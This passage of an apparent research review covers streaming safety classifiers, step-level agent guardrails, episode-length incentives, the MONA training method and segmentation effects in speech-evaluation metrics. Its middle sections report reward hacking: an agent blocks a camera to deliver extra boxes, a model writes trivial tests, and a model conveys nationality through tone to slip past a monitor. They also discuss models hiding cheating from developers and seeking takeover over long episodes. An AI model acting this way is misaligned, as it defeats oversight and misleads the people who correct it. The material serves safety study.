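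In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people mark the unsafe tokens in 300 responses. Qwen3Guard-Stream tended to raise its alarm before the first marked token, which *NExT-Guard* attributes to overreacting to single keywords. An early alarm could also be a correct forecast based on the user's request, and alarm times on unsafe responses alone can't distinguish these explanations. The NExT-Guard method needs no token labels. It starts from a classifier trained on complete responses, finds 32 internal features that are more active when a response is unsafe, and adds up their weighted activity at each token. Its alarms came close to the first marked token.

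On SentGuard's own benchmark, though, Qwen3Guard-Stream caught only 37% of unsafe responses within two sentences, compared with 90% for SentGuard. The benchmark includes reasoning text, in which harm can emerge gradually, and SentGuard was trained on data produced the same way as the benchmark.

Accuracy scores also conflict. Fang and colleagues report an average F1 of 84% for NExT-Guard and 76% for the largest Qwen3Guard-Stream on three sets of responses. *PGuard* (2026), a November paper from Alibaba, reports 63% for NExT-Guard and 83% for Qwen3Guard-Stream on eight sets. The Alibaba researchers built NExT-Guard on a general language model instead of a safety classifier and had to choose its alarm threshold themselves, which may explain part of its lower score.

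The test data probably differed too. On SafeRLHF, one of the shared benchmarks, Qwen3Guard-Stream scored 62% in one paper and 93% in the other. The Qwen team reports 63% to 65%, depending on whether borderline content counts as unsafe, so this choice can't explain the difference. The two papers may have used different samples or labels for SafeRLHF.

### False alarms over many checks

More checks also mean more chances for a false alarm. If each check on a safe response has a false-alarm probability of p, and the checks are independent, then over n checks

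P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A single check at the end of a response might have a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. At that rate, 50 sentence checks have a 4.9% chance of at least one false alarm, and 1,000 token checks have a 63% chance. To keep the total at 5% over 1,000 checks, each check would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.005%.

Yu and colleagues saw a large increase of this kind when they applied Qwen3Guard-Gen, a classifier for complete responses, to partial ones. The classifier had an F1 of 95% on the complete responses in their benchmark, but when it checked the text after every sentence, it flagged 45% of the safe responses at least once. Part of the increase may have come from the unfamiliar partial text rather than the number of checks.

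In practice, successive checks read almost the same text, so they are not independent and false alarms tend to come in runs. Suppose that 0.1% of checks still give a false alarm, but each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another. A run then lasts ten checks on average, and the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 checks is about 10%, compared with 63% if the checks were independent. Checking only every tenth token would lower it further, but only to about 6%.

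A persistence rule, such as Qwen3Guard-Stream's two-token rule, raises the alarm only after several unsafe verdicts in a row. With independent checks, requiring two in a row would reduce the chance of a false alarm from 63% to about 0.1%. When errors come in runs like those in the example, the same rule would reduce the chance only from 10% to 9%. Requiring 20 in a row would reduce it to about 1% in that second case, but would also delay every correct alarm by 19 tokens.

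Smoothing has a similar cost. A common method keeps a moving average m of the scores:

m(now) = α · score + (1 − α) · m(before)

With α = 0.1, when the score jumps from 0 to 1, the average rises only to 0.1 on that check. If the score stays at 1, the average passes 0.5 on the seventh check, counting the first. The delay matters most when the harmful part is short, such as a private phone number.

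*PGuard* smooths the language model's internal features with moving averages over several lengths of time. Among the responses it flagged on one benchmark, about 93% had scores above 0.5 for at least 50 tokens in a row, compared with 60% to 69% for a version that used only the current token. The smoothed scores were more stable but not necessarily more accurate, because these percentages include both correct and false alarms. Every version had a false-alarm rate of about 0.2% on responses to simple instructions and 4% to 5% on real user conversations.

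A system can also run a second check instead of waiting for more tokens. In *FreoStream*, by Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), a token flagged as unsafe triggers a slower check that predicts how the response will continue and reasons about the whole. The system blocks the response only if both checks find it unsafe. On four sets of sensitive but harmless requests, this reduced wrongful blocking from 28.7% to 7.2%, while the share of attacks that produced harmful output rose from 12.0% to 12.5%. The model keeps writing during the second check, so the system must withhold the flagged text or risk showing it to the user.

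### Harm in a sequence of acceptable steps

Whether a step is safe depends on the steps before it, so a classifier that sees only the current step can miss the harm. For example, a robot may stack boxes in a corridor that are each harmless alone, until the tenth blocks a fire exit. A software agent may have permission to read customer records, write a report and send email, but not to email those records to an outside address.

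One classifier in the *AgentDoG* (2026) comparison could read only 8,192 tokens, too few for complete runs, so the researchers gave it one turn at a time and counted a run as unsafe if the classifier flagged any turn. This procedure can miss harm that appears only when several turns are read together, and it makes false alarms more likely in longer runs. If errors are independent and the false-alarm rate is 2% per turn, a safe run of 64 turns has a 73% chance of being labeled unsafe.

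Some agent safety benchmarks label only whole runs, while others mark individual steps. *ATBench* (2026) gives each completed run one verdict and no step labels, so it tests how well a classifier audits finished runs, not whether it would have intervened in time. *DriftNet* (2026) describes two datasets that mark steps. StepShield marks where an agent's rogue behavior begins, and TraceSafe inserts a risk into exactly one step of each run.

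*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same classifiers on whole runs and on single steps. The table shows their average accuracy on three benchmarks of the first kind and two of the second.

| Classifier | Whole runs | Single steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| AgentDoG | 74.1% | 52.5% |
| ShieldAgent | 76.4% | 60.8% |
| TS-Guard | 71.5% | 84.0% |
| StepGuard | 83.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 81.3% |

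AgentDoG did better than TS-Guard at judging whole runs and much worse at judging single steps. On one of the step benchmarks, AgentDoG had an accuracy of 51% and an F1 of 67%. A classifier that flags every step gets about these scores when half the steps are unsafe, so AgentDoG probably flagged almost all of them. But the whole-run and step benchmarks also contain different tasks and risks, and TS-Guard's developers created both step benchmarks, so the reversal can't be attributed only to the difference between judging whole runs and judging single steps.

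To create step labels for training, Zheng and colleagues simulate a run with one planned unsafe action. They keep the history before that action and generate two safe alternatives, one in which the agent declines and one in which it completes the task another way. Because the safe and unsafe actions follow the same history, the classifier can't tell them apart from the history alone. In two simulated environments, checking an agent's actions with StepGuard reduced the success rate of attacks by 77% and the agent's performance on ordinary tasks by 2.8 percentage points.

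Some harmful runs have no clear first unsafe step. *DreamGuard* (2026) marks the earliest action that would cause a concrete hazard by itself. If reviewers can't identify that action reliably, the run keeps its overall label but doesn't count toward the timing scores. This avoids inventing a precise onset, but runs in which harm builds up gradually are probably the most likely to be excluded, so the timing scores may mostly describe the clearer cases.

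### Deciding when to intervene

A single onset also doesn't show how long intervention remains useful. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, mark three points in each unsafe run: the first step at which the risk is visible, the step that breaks the rules, and the last step at which intervention can still prevent the harm. Before each action, their classifier can let the agent continue, ask for clarification or stop it. The score for each choice depends on the stage. In the example of the customer records, the scores could look like this:

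| Agent's next action | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. Read customer records for an authorized report | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2. Write the report | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3. Look up an outside contact as a possible recipient | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 4. Add the outside contact to the recipients | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| 5. Attach the report | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| 6. Send the email | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The risk becomes visible at step 3, the agent breaks the rules at step 4, and step 6 is the last chance to prevent the harm. If the classifier allows all six actions, a single penalty for the whole run would also penalize its correct decisions to continue at steps 1 and 2. Gu and colleagues instead compare each decision with others sampled at the same step. Suppose two of four sampled decisions at step 3 are to ask, one is to stop and one is to continue. Subtracting the average score of the other three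 from each decision's score gives an advantage of +0.83 for each decision to ask, +0.17 for stopping and −1.83 for continuing.

Most steps in a run need no intervention and would dominate training under ordinary averaging, so the method gives safe steps and intervention steps equal total weight. Across five benchmarks, StepSafe scored 53.0 on Youden's J, compared with 46.2 for the best earlier open classifier. Youden's J is the percentage of unsafe cases caught plus the percentage of safe cases allowed, minus 100, so a classifier that flags everything scores 0.

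### Limits per episode and per hour

Constrained reinforcement learning lets a designer accept a small amount of risk by maximizing reward while keeping the expected total of a separate quantity, such as the number of collisions, below a limit. In an episodic task, the limit usually applies to the average episode, so its strictness depends on where episodes end.

Suppose a warehouse robot has one collision every ten hours on average, and the limit is 0.2 collisions per episode. With eight-hour episodes, the robot averages 0.8 collisions per episode and exceeds the limit. With one-hour episodes, the same behavior averages 0.1 and meets the limit. A designer who shortens episodes for another reason, such as discouraging long plans, therefore has to lower the limit too. The robot would exceed a limit of 0.025 collisions per hour with either episode length.

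Discounting future harm weakens the limit on it. A limit on the long-run average avoids this, but any finite number of collisions at the start leaves that average unchanged. A limit on every 24-hour period would cover both early and late collisions, but it requires choosing another boundary.

Limits per hour can mislead when the risk comes from particular events. If a robot is dangerous only while handing someone a knife, leaving it idle for longer lowers its accident rate per hour without making any handover safer. A limit per handover would be more informative.

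Functional safety engineering, which deals with equipment such as emergency brakes and automatic shutdown systems, uses both kinds of limit. For safety functions that have to act at most once a year, the standard IEC 61508 limits the average probability of failure when needed, and for those that act more often or continuously, it limits the number of dangerous failures per hour. At the second of its four safety levels, the range is a 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 probability of failure each time the function is needed, or one dangerous failure per 10 million hours to one per 1 million hours.

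A brake that fails once in 1,000 uses would fail about once in 1,000 years if used once a year, but about every 17 hours if used every minute.

For a streaming guardrail, each unsafe response is a demand. StreamGuard missed 4.9% of them in its timing test. At that rate, a classifier would let through about 49 a day if the model produced 1,000 unsafe responses a day, but only about one every 20 days if the model produced one a day. The miss rate alone therefore doesn't determine how often users encounter harm. In a continuous conversation, the number of demands also depends on whether two harmful remarks a few seconds apart count as one event or two. Counting harmful seconds per hour of speech would avoid that choice, though someone would still have to mark when each remark became harmful.

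## Episode length and how far ahead a system learns to plan

The span over which training passes credit affects which behavior a model learns, while a guardrail tries to catch harmful behavior the model can already produce. Training reinforces an action for every reward that follows within that span, however the action brought the reward about. Suppose a coding agent writes its own tests and then earns a reward for each test its program passes. Training favors easy tests if credit for those rewards reaches the step where the agent wrote the tests, but this incentive disappears if the span ends once the tests are written. A long span lets an agent learn useful preparation, such as reading the documentation before editing, but also lets it learn to tamper with whatever determines its later rewards.

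### Intended and incentivized episodes

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023), about whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later, distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit that a designer calls an episode, such as a chess game or a conversation. The incentivized episode is the period after an action during which training penalizes the model for ignoring the action's consequences. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, no update can depend on anything that happens after July 1, so the incentivized episode lasts at most six months and may be much shorter.

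Suppose a model cares only about reward in the current episode, and seizing control of its reward process would take at least six months. If its episodes are shorter than that, it has no reason to take part in such a plan. But designers can lengthen an episode by accident. If they sometimes go back and edit recorded rewards, a model might learn to protect its record indefinitely.

The two kinds of episode can differ. For example, a designer might treat each daily conversation between an assistant and a user as one episode, with the user's rating out of 10 as the reward. The software saves notes from each conversation and loads them into the next. An ordinary conversation gets a 6. The assistant can also ask what kind of flattery the user enjoys and save the answer. Asking lowers today's rating by 1, but the note raises tomorrow's by 3.

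If the algorithm compares several continuations of the same conversation, they all start with the same notes. Asking then earns 8 instead of 9 if there is a note from yesterday, and 5 instead of 6 if there isn't. Training therefore discourages asking, and the incentivized episode is one conversation, as the designer intended.

Now suppose the company trains ten versions of the assistant this way, tests each on a separate group of users for 30 days, and keeps the one with the highest average rating. A version that never asks averages 6. A version that always asks gets 5 on the first day and 8 on every later day, for an average of 7.9, so the company keeps it. The reward for each conversation hasn't changed, but the incentivized episode is now up to 30 days long.

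Carlsmith calls this kind of extra selection an outer loop and notes that it may exert much weaker pressure than the updates inside the loop. Researchers who try several training methods and keep the best also create an outer loop.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, so an episode doesn't have to match a transcript. If a model earns one reward for its work and a separate one for reporting mistakes in that work, a single transcript contains two episodes. An episode can also span several transcripts that contribute to one reward.

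### Leaks across the boundary

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a simple test for incentives that leak from one intended episode into the next. An agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. At every step it cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did one step earlier:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
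|---|---:|---:|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step but lowers the next reward by 1. The discount factor is 0, so each step is meant to be its own episode, and the agent passes the test if it defects. Cooperation stands for any action, such as the assistant's questions about flattery, that gives up reward now to create an easier situation later.

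Agents trained with REINFORCE almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. One reason is that an agent inclined to cooperate has probably just done so, which raises its reward when the agents are compared. Another is that an outer loop can measure performance over several steps. A different outer loop that maximized total reward over several steps also produced cooperation.

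Even without an outer loop, Q-learning failed in three of five runs, with the agent cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. With a discount factor of 0, Q-learning estimates the average reward of each action, and in this test the agent couldn't observe its previous action. Suppose the current action matches the previous one in 90% of the data. Cooperating then averages 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1, and defecting averages 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.4. Cooperation looks better, although defecting would have earned more at every step. The same could happen with the assistant if the algorithm compared conversations that started with different notes, since the users the assistant questions today may be the ones it questioned yesterday.

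The proposed fix, context swapping, moves each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step. An agent that cooperates then improves another agent's next reward instead of its own. In the conversation example, each user would get a different version of the assistant every day. Context swapping reduced cooperation to close to the level seen without an outer loop. However, agents in small populations with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

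The fix, context swapping, was not effective in a simulated news service. Users there became more interested in the topics they saw, and those who liked the articles visited more often. Population-based training selected recommenders for how accurately they predicted clicks. Accuracy rose faster than with ordinary training, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, those from population-based training changed users more than equally accurate ones from ordinary training. The simulation assumes that recommendations change users, so it can show that the training method affects how much users change, but not how large the effect is on a real service.

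### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Blocking credit from later steps leaves a problem, because a model still has to learn tasks that take many steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed getting the necessary foresight from an overseer. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the expected return, which includes later rewards. MONA instead maximizes, at each step,

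r(t) + approval(t)

Here r(t) is the immediate reward, and approval(t) is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer may use predictions to make this estimate, but must not use what actually happened after the action. TAMER similarly relies on a trainer's foresight. So does ordinary chatbot training in which people rate single replies, as the MONA team points out in a follow-up post, *MONA three month later*.

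MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two actions together earn a high return in an undesired way that none of them could achieve alone. It doesn't require the overseer to recognize the hack. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence the states or rewards of later steps, whereas an ordinary agent does. A MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by making a bad action look helpful.

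In Camera Dropbox, one test of MONA, an agent on a small grid earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 on each step that doesn't. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole, so the agent is meant to deliver only one box. But the agent can also block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in. Ordinary training credits the blocking move with the second reward of 1 that it makes possible. Under MONA, the move gets only its immediate −0.01 plus the overseer's approval, and the overseer has no reason to approve it because blocking the camera doesn't help deliver a single box.

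*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from the original project's released data for agents trained with PPO. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9%. The approval used to train it came from the value function of a policy already known to behave well, which predicts outcomes far better than a real overseer would.

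Farquhar and colleagues also added noise to the approval signal and tested longer spans, in which actual rewards counted for a fixed number of steps before approval took over. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer span to do the task well, but if the span was too long, it learned to block the camera. Even with a lot of noise, some spans in between gave good performance without cheating. Rewards just beyond such a span can still affect the agent indirectly, because they shape its later actions within the span.

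### Two tests with a language model

The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps each. In the first, the model wrote tests from a description of a programming problem and then wrote the program. A judge model scored whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the whole problem, and the program earned reward for passing them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but wrote better programs. These results held over ten runs of each method. However, the starting point was unusual because the model was prompted to program badly, to leave room for improvement.

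In the second test, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision using only that version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

The ordinary model scored higher than is possible without using nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to pass the information on through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without nationality. Changing only the nationality in an application sharply lowered the ordinary model's score but not the MONA model's.

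Both methods received the same feedback in these tests, so the comparison isolates the effect of the credit span. But the researchers chose settings with a known two-step hack, and experiments in a multi-agent auction were inconclusive.

The follow-up post also reports that the monitor's penalty probably didn't cause the model to hide nationality in the loan experiment. In one run, the team had accidentally reversed the monitor's signal, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality, yet it still hid the information in much the same way. The team suspects that earlier safety training had already made the model reluctant to mention nationality. In Camera Dropbox, the team also started training from a policy that already cheated, and MONA removed the cheating, so its benefit there cannot have come only from keeping the model from discovering the hack.

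### When approval depends on outcomes

Showing an overseer what an action leads to can improve its judgment, but it can also bring the hack back. In the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each rewritten application, and used the result as approval. The model being trained once again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the fixed copy responded to the tone.

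Expert forecasts could cause the same problem. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would then approve the rewrite without knowing why it worked. In the extreme case, an overseer who waits for the final result and passes it back as approval has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

For Camera Dropbox, Heath tried a more realistic source of approval: classifiers that learned to predict whether an action was part of intended behavior or cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most configurations ran only once. An agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to cheat, as Heath acknowledges, so this result doesn't show that learned approval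 is safe. Heath reran the simpler version of the original experiment, with a table instead of a neural network, but took the PPO figures from the released data. There is still little independent evidence for MONA with neural networks.

### What a short span costs

A MONA agent can learn only plans whose steps seem useful to the overseer. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but later proved brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it. That would have weakened AlphaGo's play without preventing reward hacking, because the rules of Go define winning exactly. Giving up some performance makes more sense when success is easy to fake and failures would be serious. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could usually still detect and correct reward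 hacking.

Redwood Research suggests a way to recover some of the lost performance, though it gives no experimental results. MONA might train a model to pursue the return of each action separately. Developers could then set the approval to zero on real tasks and tell the model so. Every action's return would then equal the final reward, so the model would in theory perform as well as one trained in the ordinary way. A model that cared about only one action at a time would still find it hard to take over, unless it colluded with itself across actions.

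MONA also can't prevent a hack that fits into one step. In the programming test, the model could write a program that looks up the expected answer to each test. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise choosing steps small enough that the overseer can judge each one accurately and no single step can cause unacceptable harm. A single web request might qualify. If one step is a whole afternoon of work by a software agent, MONA can't stop the agent from rigging a test and exploiting it within that step.

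### Long-term goals from other sources

A model can learn goals that extend further into the future than its training rewards. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a model trains to collect gold coins within ten minutes. "Collect as many coins as possible in ten minutes" and "collect as many coins as possible ever" may earn the same reward, so training doesn't rule out the second goal. Which one the model learns could depend on something else, such as which is simpler to represent. Similarly, evolution has run for only a few billion years, yet some people care about what happens a trillion years from now. Farquhar and colleagues concede that if developers give a MONA-trained model a strong character, it may pursue multi-step hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

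Carlsmith suspects that a model trained on month-long episodes is somewhat more likely to develop goals that extend beyond a month than one trained on shorter episodes, because it has more practice predicting distant consequences, but calls part of this intuition "very hazy". Training would still penalize the model whenever it gave up reward within the month for something later.

Short episodes carry a related risk when the feedback rewards foresight. Suppose an overseer rewards actions that seem likely to make a company successful in three years. The reward arrives immediately, but it encourages the model to think years ahead. The overseer may also be unable to tell whether the model is aiming for that success or for something else that looks the same so far. This concern also applies to MONA, because its approval feedback depends on a judgment about the future.

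Isolating episodes can even help an unwanted goal survive. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* considers a model that is rewarded for a task in one episode and for honestly reporting any cheating in a later one. A model that wants reward across all its episodes might hide the cheating so that developers don't close the loophole, and would then lose reward in the second episode. Training would push it either to care only about the current episode or to conceal its broader goal. If episodes never affected one another, the broader goal might not reduce the model's reward, and training could leave it in place.

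If a near-future model pursues reward for its own sake, the post gives a 55% chance that it cares only about the current episode, a 25% chance that it pursues reward across episodes and hides this to avoid correction, and a 20% chance that it pursues reward across episodes without hiding it. These are tentative personal estimates.

Even a model that cares only about the current episode may behave differently once deployed, where it might receive no reward and has to generalize from training. Redwood Research argues that the danger then depends on how long the model thinks its episode is. A model that expects a reward after each small programming task has little time to take control of anything before the episode ends, but if it treats weeks of deployment as a single episode, taking control could become a workable way to get a high reward.

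## How segmentation changes evaluation scores

An evaluator also has to divide a behavior stream into segments before scoring it, and the choice of segments can change which system looks better. In the example of the voice assistant that answered too late, the assistant spoke 2.2 seconds after the user's question ended. But if the evaluator treats the user's follow-up as the turn to answer, the assistant spoke before that turn ended, so its latency is negative. Jung and colleagues explain that Full-Duplex-Bench records negative latencies as zero. The same answer could therefore look slow or instant, depending on which turn the evaluator chooses.

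### Latency in live translation

A simultaneous translation system translates while the speaker is still talking. *Better Late Than Never* (Polák, Papi and colleagues, 2025) defines its true latency as the average time between when the speaker finishes a word and when its translation appears. Calculating this requires an accurate transcript and a word-by-word match between the two languages. Evaluators often don't have these, so they use approximations. The five approximations used as official latency metrics at IWSLT 2023, a speech translation competition, ranked the same systems differently.

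One common approximation, Average Lagging, compares the translation with an ideal schedule that spreads the words evenly over the audio:

lag of word i = d(i) − (i − 1) · T / N

Here d(i) is the time when word i of the translation appears, T is the length of the audio and N is the number of words in a reference translation. The metric averages these lags.

The even schedule works poorly on long recordings. Suppose a speaker says ten words in 10 seconds, pauses for 20 seconds and says ten more words in the next 10. A system translates each word two seconds after the speaker starts it. The ideal schedule for the whole 40 seconds has one word every two seconds, which puts the eleventh word at 20 seconds. The speaker doesn't start that word until 30 seconds and its translation appears at 32, so its lag is 12 seconds. The tenth word has a lag of −7 seconds. If the evaluator cuts the recording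 into its two sentences, every word has a lag of two seconds.

Most tests therefore cut recordings into sentences beforehand, but when a sentence's audio runs out, the test software makes the system output the rest of the translation and adds no further delay. In live use, the system would first have to detect that the sentence had ended. Polák and colleagues found that systems with latencies of one to two seconds produced 41% of their words after the audio ended, and systems with latencies of four to five seconds produced 72%.

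Some systems produced a few words quickly and left most of the translation until the audio ended. One of them had an Average Lagging score of 4.9 seconds and a true latency of 0.9 seconds. The second figure is also misleading, because true latency as measured here excludes words that appear after the audio ends. Average Lagging matched true latency on which system was faster in 64% of 4,900 pairs. Excluding the systems that left most of the translation until the end raised this to 96%. A new metric, YAAL, matched true latency in 98% of all pairs, partly because it excludes the same late words. Polák and colleagues therefore recommend a separate check for systems that translate far fewer words during the audio than their latency would suggest.

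### Matching long output to sentences

After a system has translated a continuous recording, the evaluator can add sentence boundaries to the output, which is called resegmentation. Software matches the translated words to the sentences of a reference translation, whose times in the source audio are known, and then calculates latency within each sentence.

StreamLAAL, an existing metric for long audio, does this with a tool that minimizes word errors against the reference. Polák and colleagues built a replacement, SoftSegmenter, which matches words by the characters they share and never assigns a word to a sentence the speaker had not yet started when the word appeared. The table shows how often each method correctly identified the faster of two systems, judged by true latency, over 594 pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

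| Method | Agreement on long recordings |
|---|---:|
| Best metric without resegmentation | 65% |
| StreamLAAL | 82% |
| StreamLAAL's formula with SoftSegmenter | 94% |

The last two rows use the same latency formula, so the gain of 12 percentage points comes from better boundaries. For English to Japanese, agreement rose from 63% to 89%. True latency, the standard for comparison, also depended partly on segmentation here, because the researchers had to cut the long output before matching its words to the source. They knew the correct boundaries in another test, which used short outputs joined end to end. SoftSegmenter raised agreement on latency from 86% to 94% in that test, while agreement on translation quality was 99% with either tool. Misplaced boundaries therefore affected latency rankings much more than quality rankings.

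When the output is speech, the evaluator also has to recover the words and when each was spoken. *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation* (Xue, Ouyang and Li, 2026) uses speech recognition to transcribe the output, locates each word in the audio and matches whole sentences by meaning. For English-to-Chinese translation, this method placed 90.9% of segments correctly, compared with 79.1% for SoftSegmenter, which often attached the start or end of one sentence to the sentence next to it.

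Long recordings also revealed a growing delay that short clips would miss. In ten-minute talks translated from English to Japanese, the delay exceeded 200 seconds by the end because the Japanese speech usually lasted longer than the English. The two systems tested had average latencies of only 2.4 and 9.4 seconds, but these averages exclude words spoken after the source ends, which have some of the longest delays.

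### Fixed windows in conversation

*An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) explains that takeover rates in *Full-Duplex-Bench* should be low when the user pauses or gives a backchannel and high when the user finishes or interrupts.

Changing which part of a clip is scored can reverse a comparison. The official turn-taking test accepts speech anywhere in the clip, so Jung and colleagues rescored the same 119 recordings, counting only words that began after the user's turn ended.

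| Model and training | Speech anywhere | Speech after the turn |
|---|---:|---:|
| Moshi, ordinary GRPO | 99% | 70% |
| Moshi, HiPLEX | 100% | 98% |
| PersonaPlex, ordinary GRPO | 88% | 36% |
| PersonaPlex, HiPLEX | 71% | 47% |

On PersonaPlex, ordinary GRPO looks better than HiPLEX under the official rule but worse under the stricter one. The stricter rule has its own weakness, since it also counts words that continue an utterance the assistant started too early.

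In *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) object to any fixed rule about when to respond, because the right delay depends on what the speaker wants. Someone who asks "What should I do?" may want an answer at once or may be thinking aloud. Their benchmark, TACT, contains 9,728 episodes, mostly from recorded conversations. At least three people labeled the speaker's intent in each, choosing from six options, including wanting an immediate answer, inviting reflection and holding the floor. Human listeners responded within a second in 78% of episodes that called for an immediate answer, but only 12% of those that called for reflection.

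TACT compares the assistant's timing with how people time their responses to the same intent:

penalty = ∫ w(t) · (H(t) − Y(t))² dt

H(t) is the share of people who would have responded by time t. Y(t) is 1 if the assistant has responded by then and 0 if it hasn't. The weight w(t) is larger at times that matter more for that intent, and t runs from two seconds before the end of the turn to five seconds after. If 80% of people would have responded by a given moment, the squared difference between H(t) and Y(t) is 0.04 if the assistant has responded and 0.64 if it hasn't. This score penalizes a slightly late response a little, whereas a fixed window would mark it as either a pass or a failure.

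Five raters judged 1,280 held-out episodes. TACT's scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with their judgments, where 1 means the same order, compared with 0.46 for the fixed-window score. Taking intent into account raised the fixed-window correlation to 0.62, a little under half of the improvement. TACT also uses annotators' opinions about when silence is acceptable, which may bring its scores closer to human ratings of the same kind of behavior.

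The choice of score changed the order of the eleven systems tested. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, set to think longer before answering, rose from seventh place with fixed windows to second with TACT. Moshi fell from second to tenth. It had placed second because its median latency was 0.26 seconds, although it also took over in more than 98% of pauses.

### Where the recording starts

How often Moshi takes over during pauses depends heavily on how the test begins. Before training Moshi with ASPIRin, Hsiao and colleagues tested the original model with and without delaying the prompt by three seconds.

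| Measure | No delay | Three-second delay |
|---|---:|---:|
| Takeovers in synthetic pauses | 98.5% | 46.7% |
| Takeovers in natural pauses | 98.0% | 49.5% |
| Turns answered | 94% | 75% |
| Delay after an interruption | 0.26 s | 1.16 s |
| Judged quality after an interruption | 0.8 | 3.9 |

The delay affected the pause scores much more than training did. With the same delay, ASPIRin training changed both rates by less than two percentage points. If the trained model were tested with the delay and the original model without it, the training would look far more effective than it was.

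Jung and colleagues had a similar problem with a version of Moshi that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning and released. Its published takeover rate in synthetic pauses was 30.7%, but Jung and colleagues measured 100%. They then varied the test protocol for both that model and the original Moshi.

| Protocol | Original Moshi | Trained version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Published scores | 44.5% | 30.7% |
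| Official protocol, as reproduced | 41.6% | 100% |
| Same, without opening greetings | 26.3% | 29.2% |
| Three seconds of silence before the clip | 40.9% | 99.3% |
| Same, with trimmed output | 13.9% | 49.6% |
| No warm-up silence on the server | 98.5% | 99.3% |

The trained version looks better than the original in the published scores and far worse in the reproduction. Without opening greetings, the two differ by only four of the 137 clips.

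Greetings affect the score because the synthetic clips are short and the pause comes only a second or two after the start, so the benchmark counts an opening greeting as taking over in the pause. This accounts for most of the trained version's 100% score, but the cause of the mismatch with the published figure is unknown. The original model comes closest to its published score when greetings count, whereas the trained version does so when they are excluded. Jung and colleagues conclude that their tests don't establish which settings produced the published results.

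The way silence is added also affects scores. Adding three seconds of silence to the audio sent to the original model left its takeover rate at about 41%, while adding three seconds to the server's warm-up raised it to 98%. Jung and colleagues trust the natural-pause clips more because they come from the middle of real conversations. However, the prompt delay in Hsiao and colleagues' test changed scores on natural pauses almost as much as on synthetic ones.

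A clip also removes the conversation that came before it. *M3-DuplexBench* (Fukuda, Ando et al., 2026) tested models on the same events with either only the current turn or the recorded history of both speakers. It subtracted the takeover rate in pauses from the rate at turn ends, so a larger gap means the model distinguishes the two better. With the history, Moshi's gap grew from 2.5 to 54.0 percentage points, while PersonaPlex's grew only from 62.1 to 66.9. Moshi seems almost unable to tell a pause from a finished turn without the history, but does so fairly well with it.

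### How well people agree on boundaries

Better human labels would not settle all of these choices. In *TurnBench* (Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues, 2026), three people labeled each of 154 conversations. They agreed closely on when events began, with F1 scores of 0.94 to 0.96 when labels up to 200 milliseconds apart counted as a match. But software had already cut the audio wherever it detected speech, so the annotators didn't place the boundaries from scratch.

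About 86% of the labeled events matched a majority label with similar start and end times. Most of the rest had similar times but different labels, typically because people disagreed about whether overlapping speech was a turn, an interruption or a backchannel. Annotators in the TACT study likewise agreed more on acceptable response times (0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on the speaker's intent (0.73).

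Some labels also depend on what happens next. When a listener starts talking over a speaker, nobody can tell yet whether the listener will take the turn. Jiang and colleagues therefore don't score how a system reacts to failed interruptions.

Automatic rules need exact cutoffs, and these vary too. Fukuda and colleagues treat an utterance of up to 0.8 seconds as a backchannel, while the HiPLEX training rules allow up to one second. A 0.9-second "oh, that's great" is a turn under the first rule and a backchannel under the second.

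### Recomputing the result

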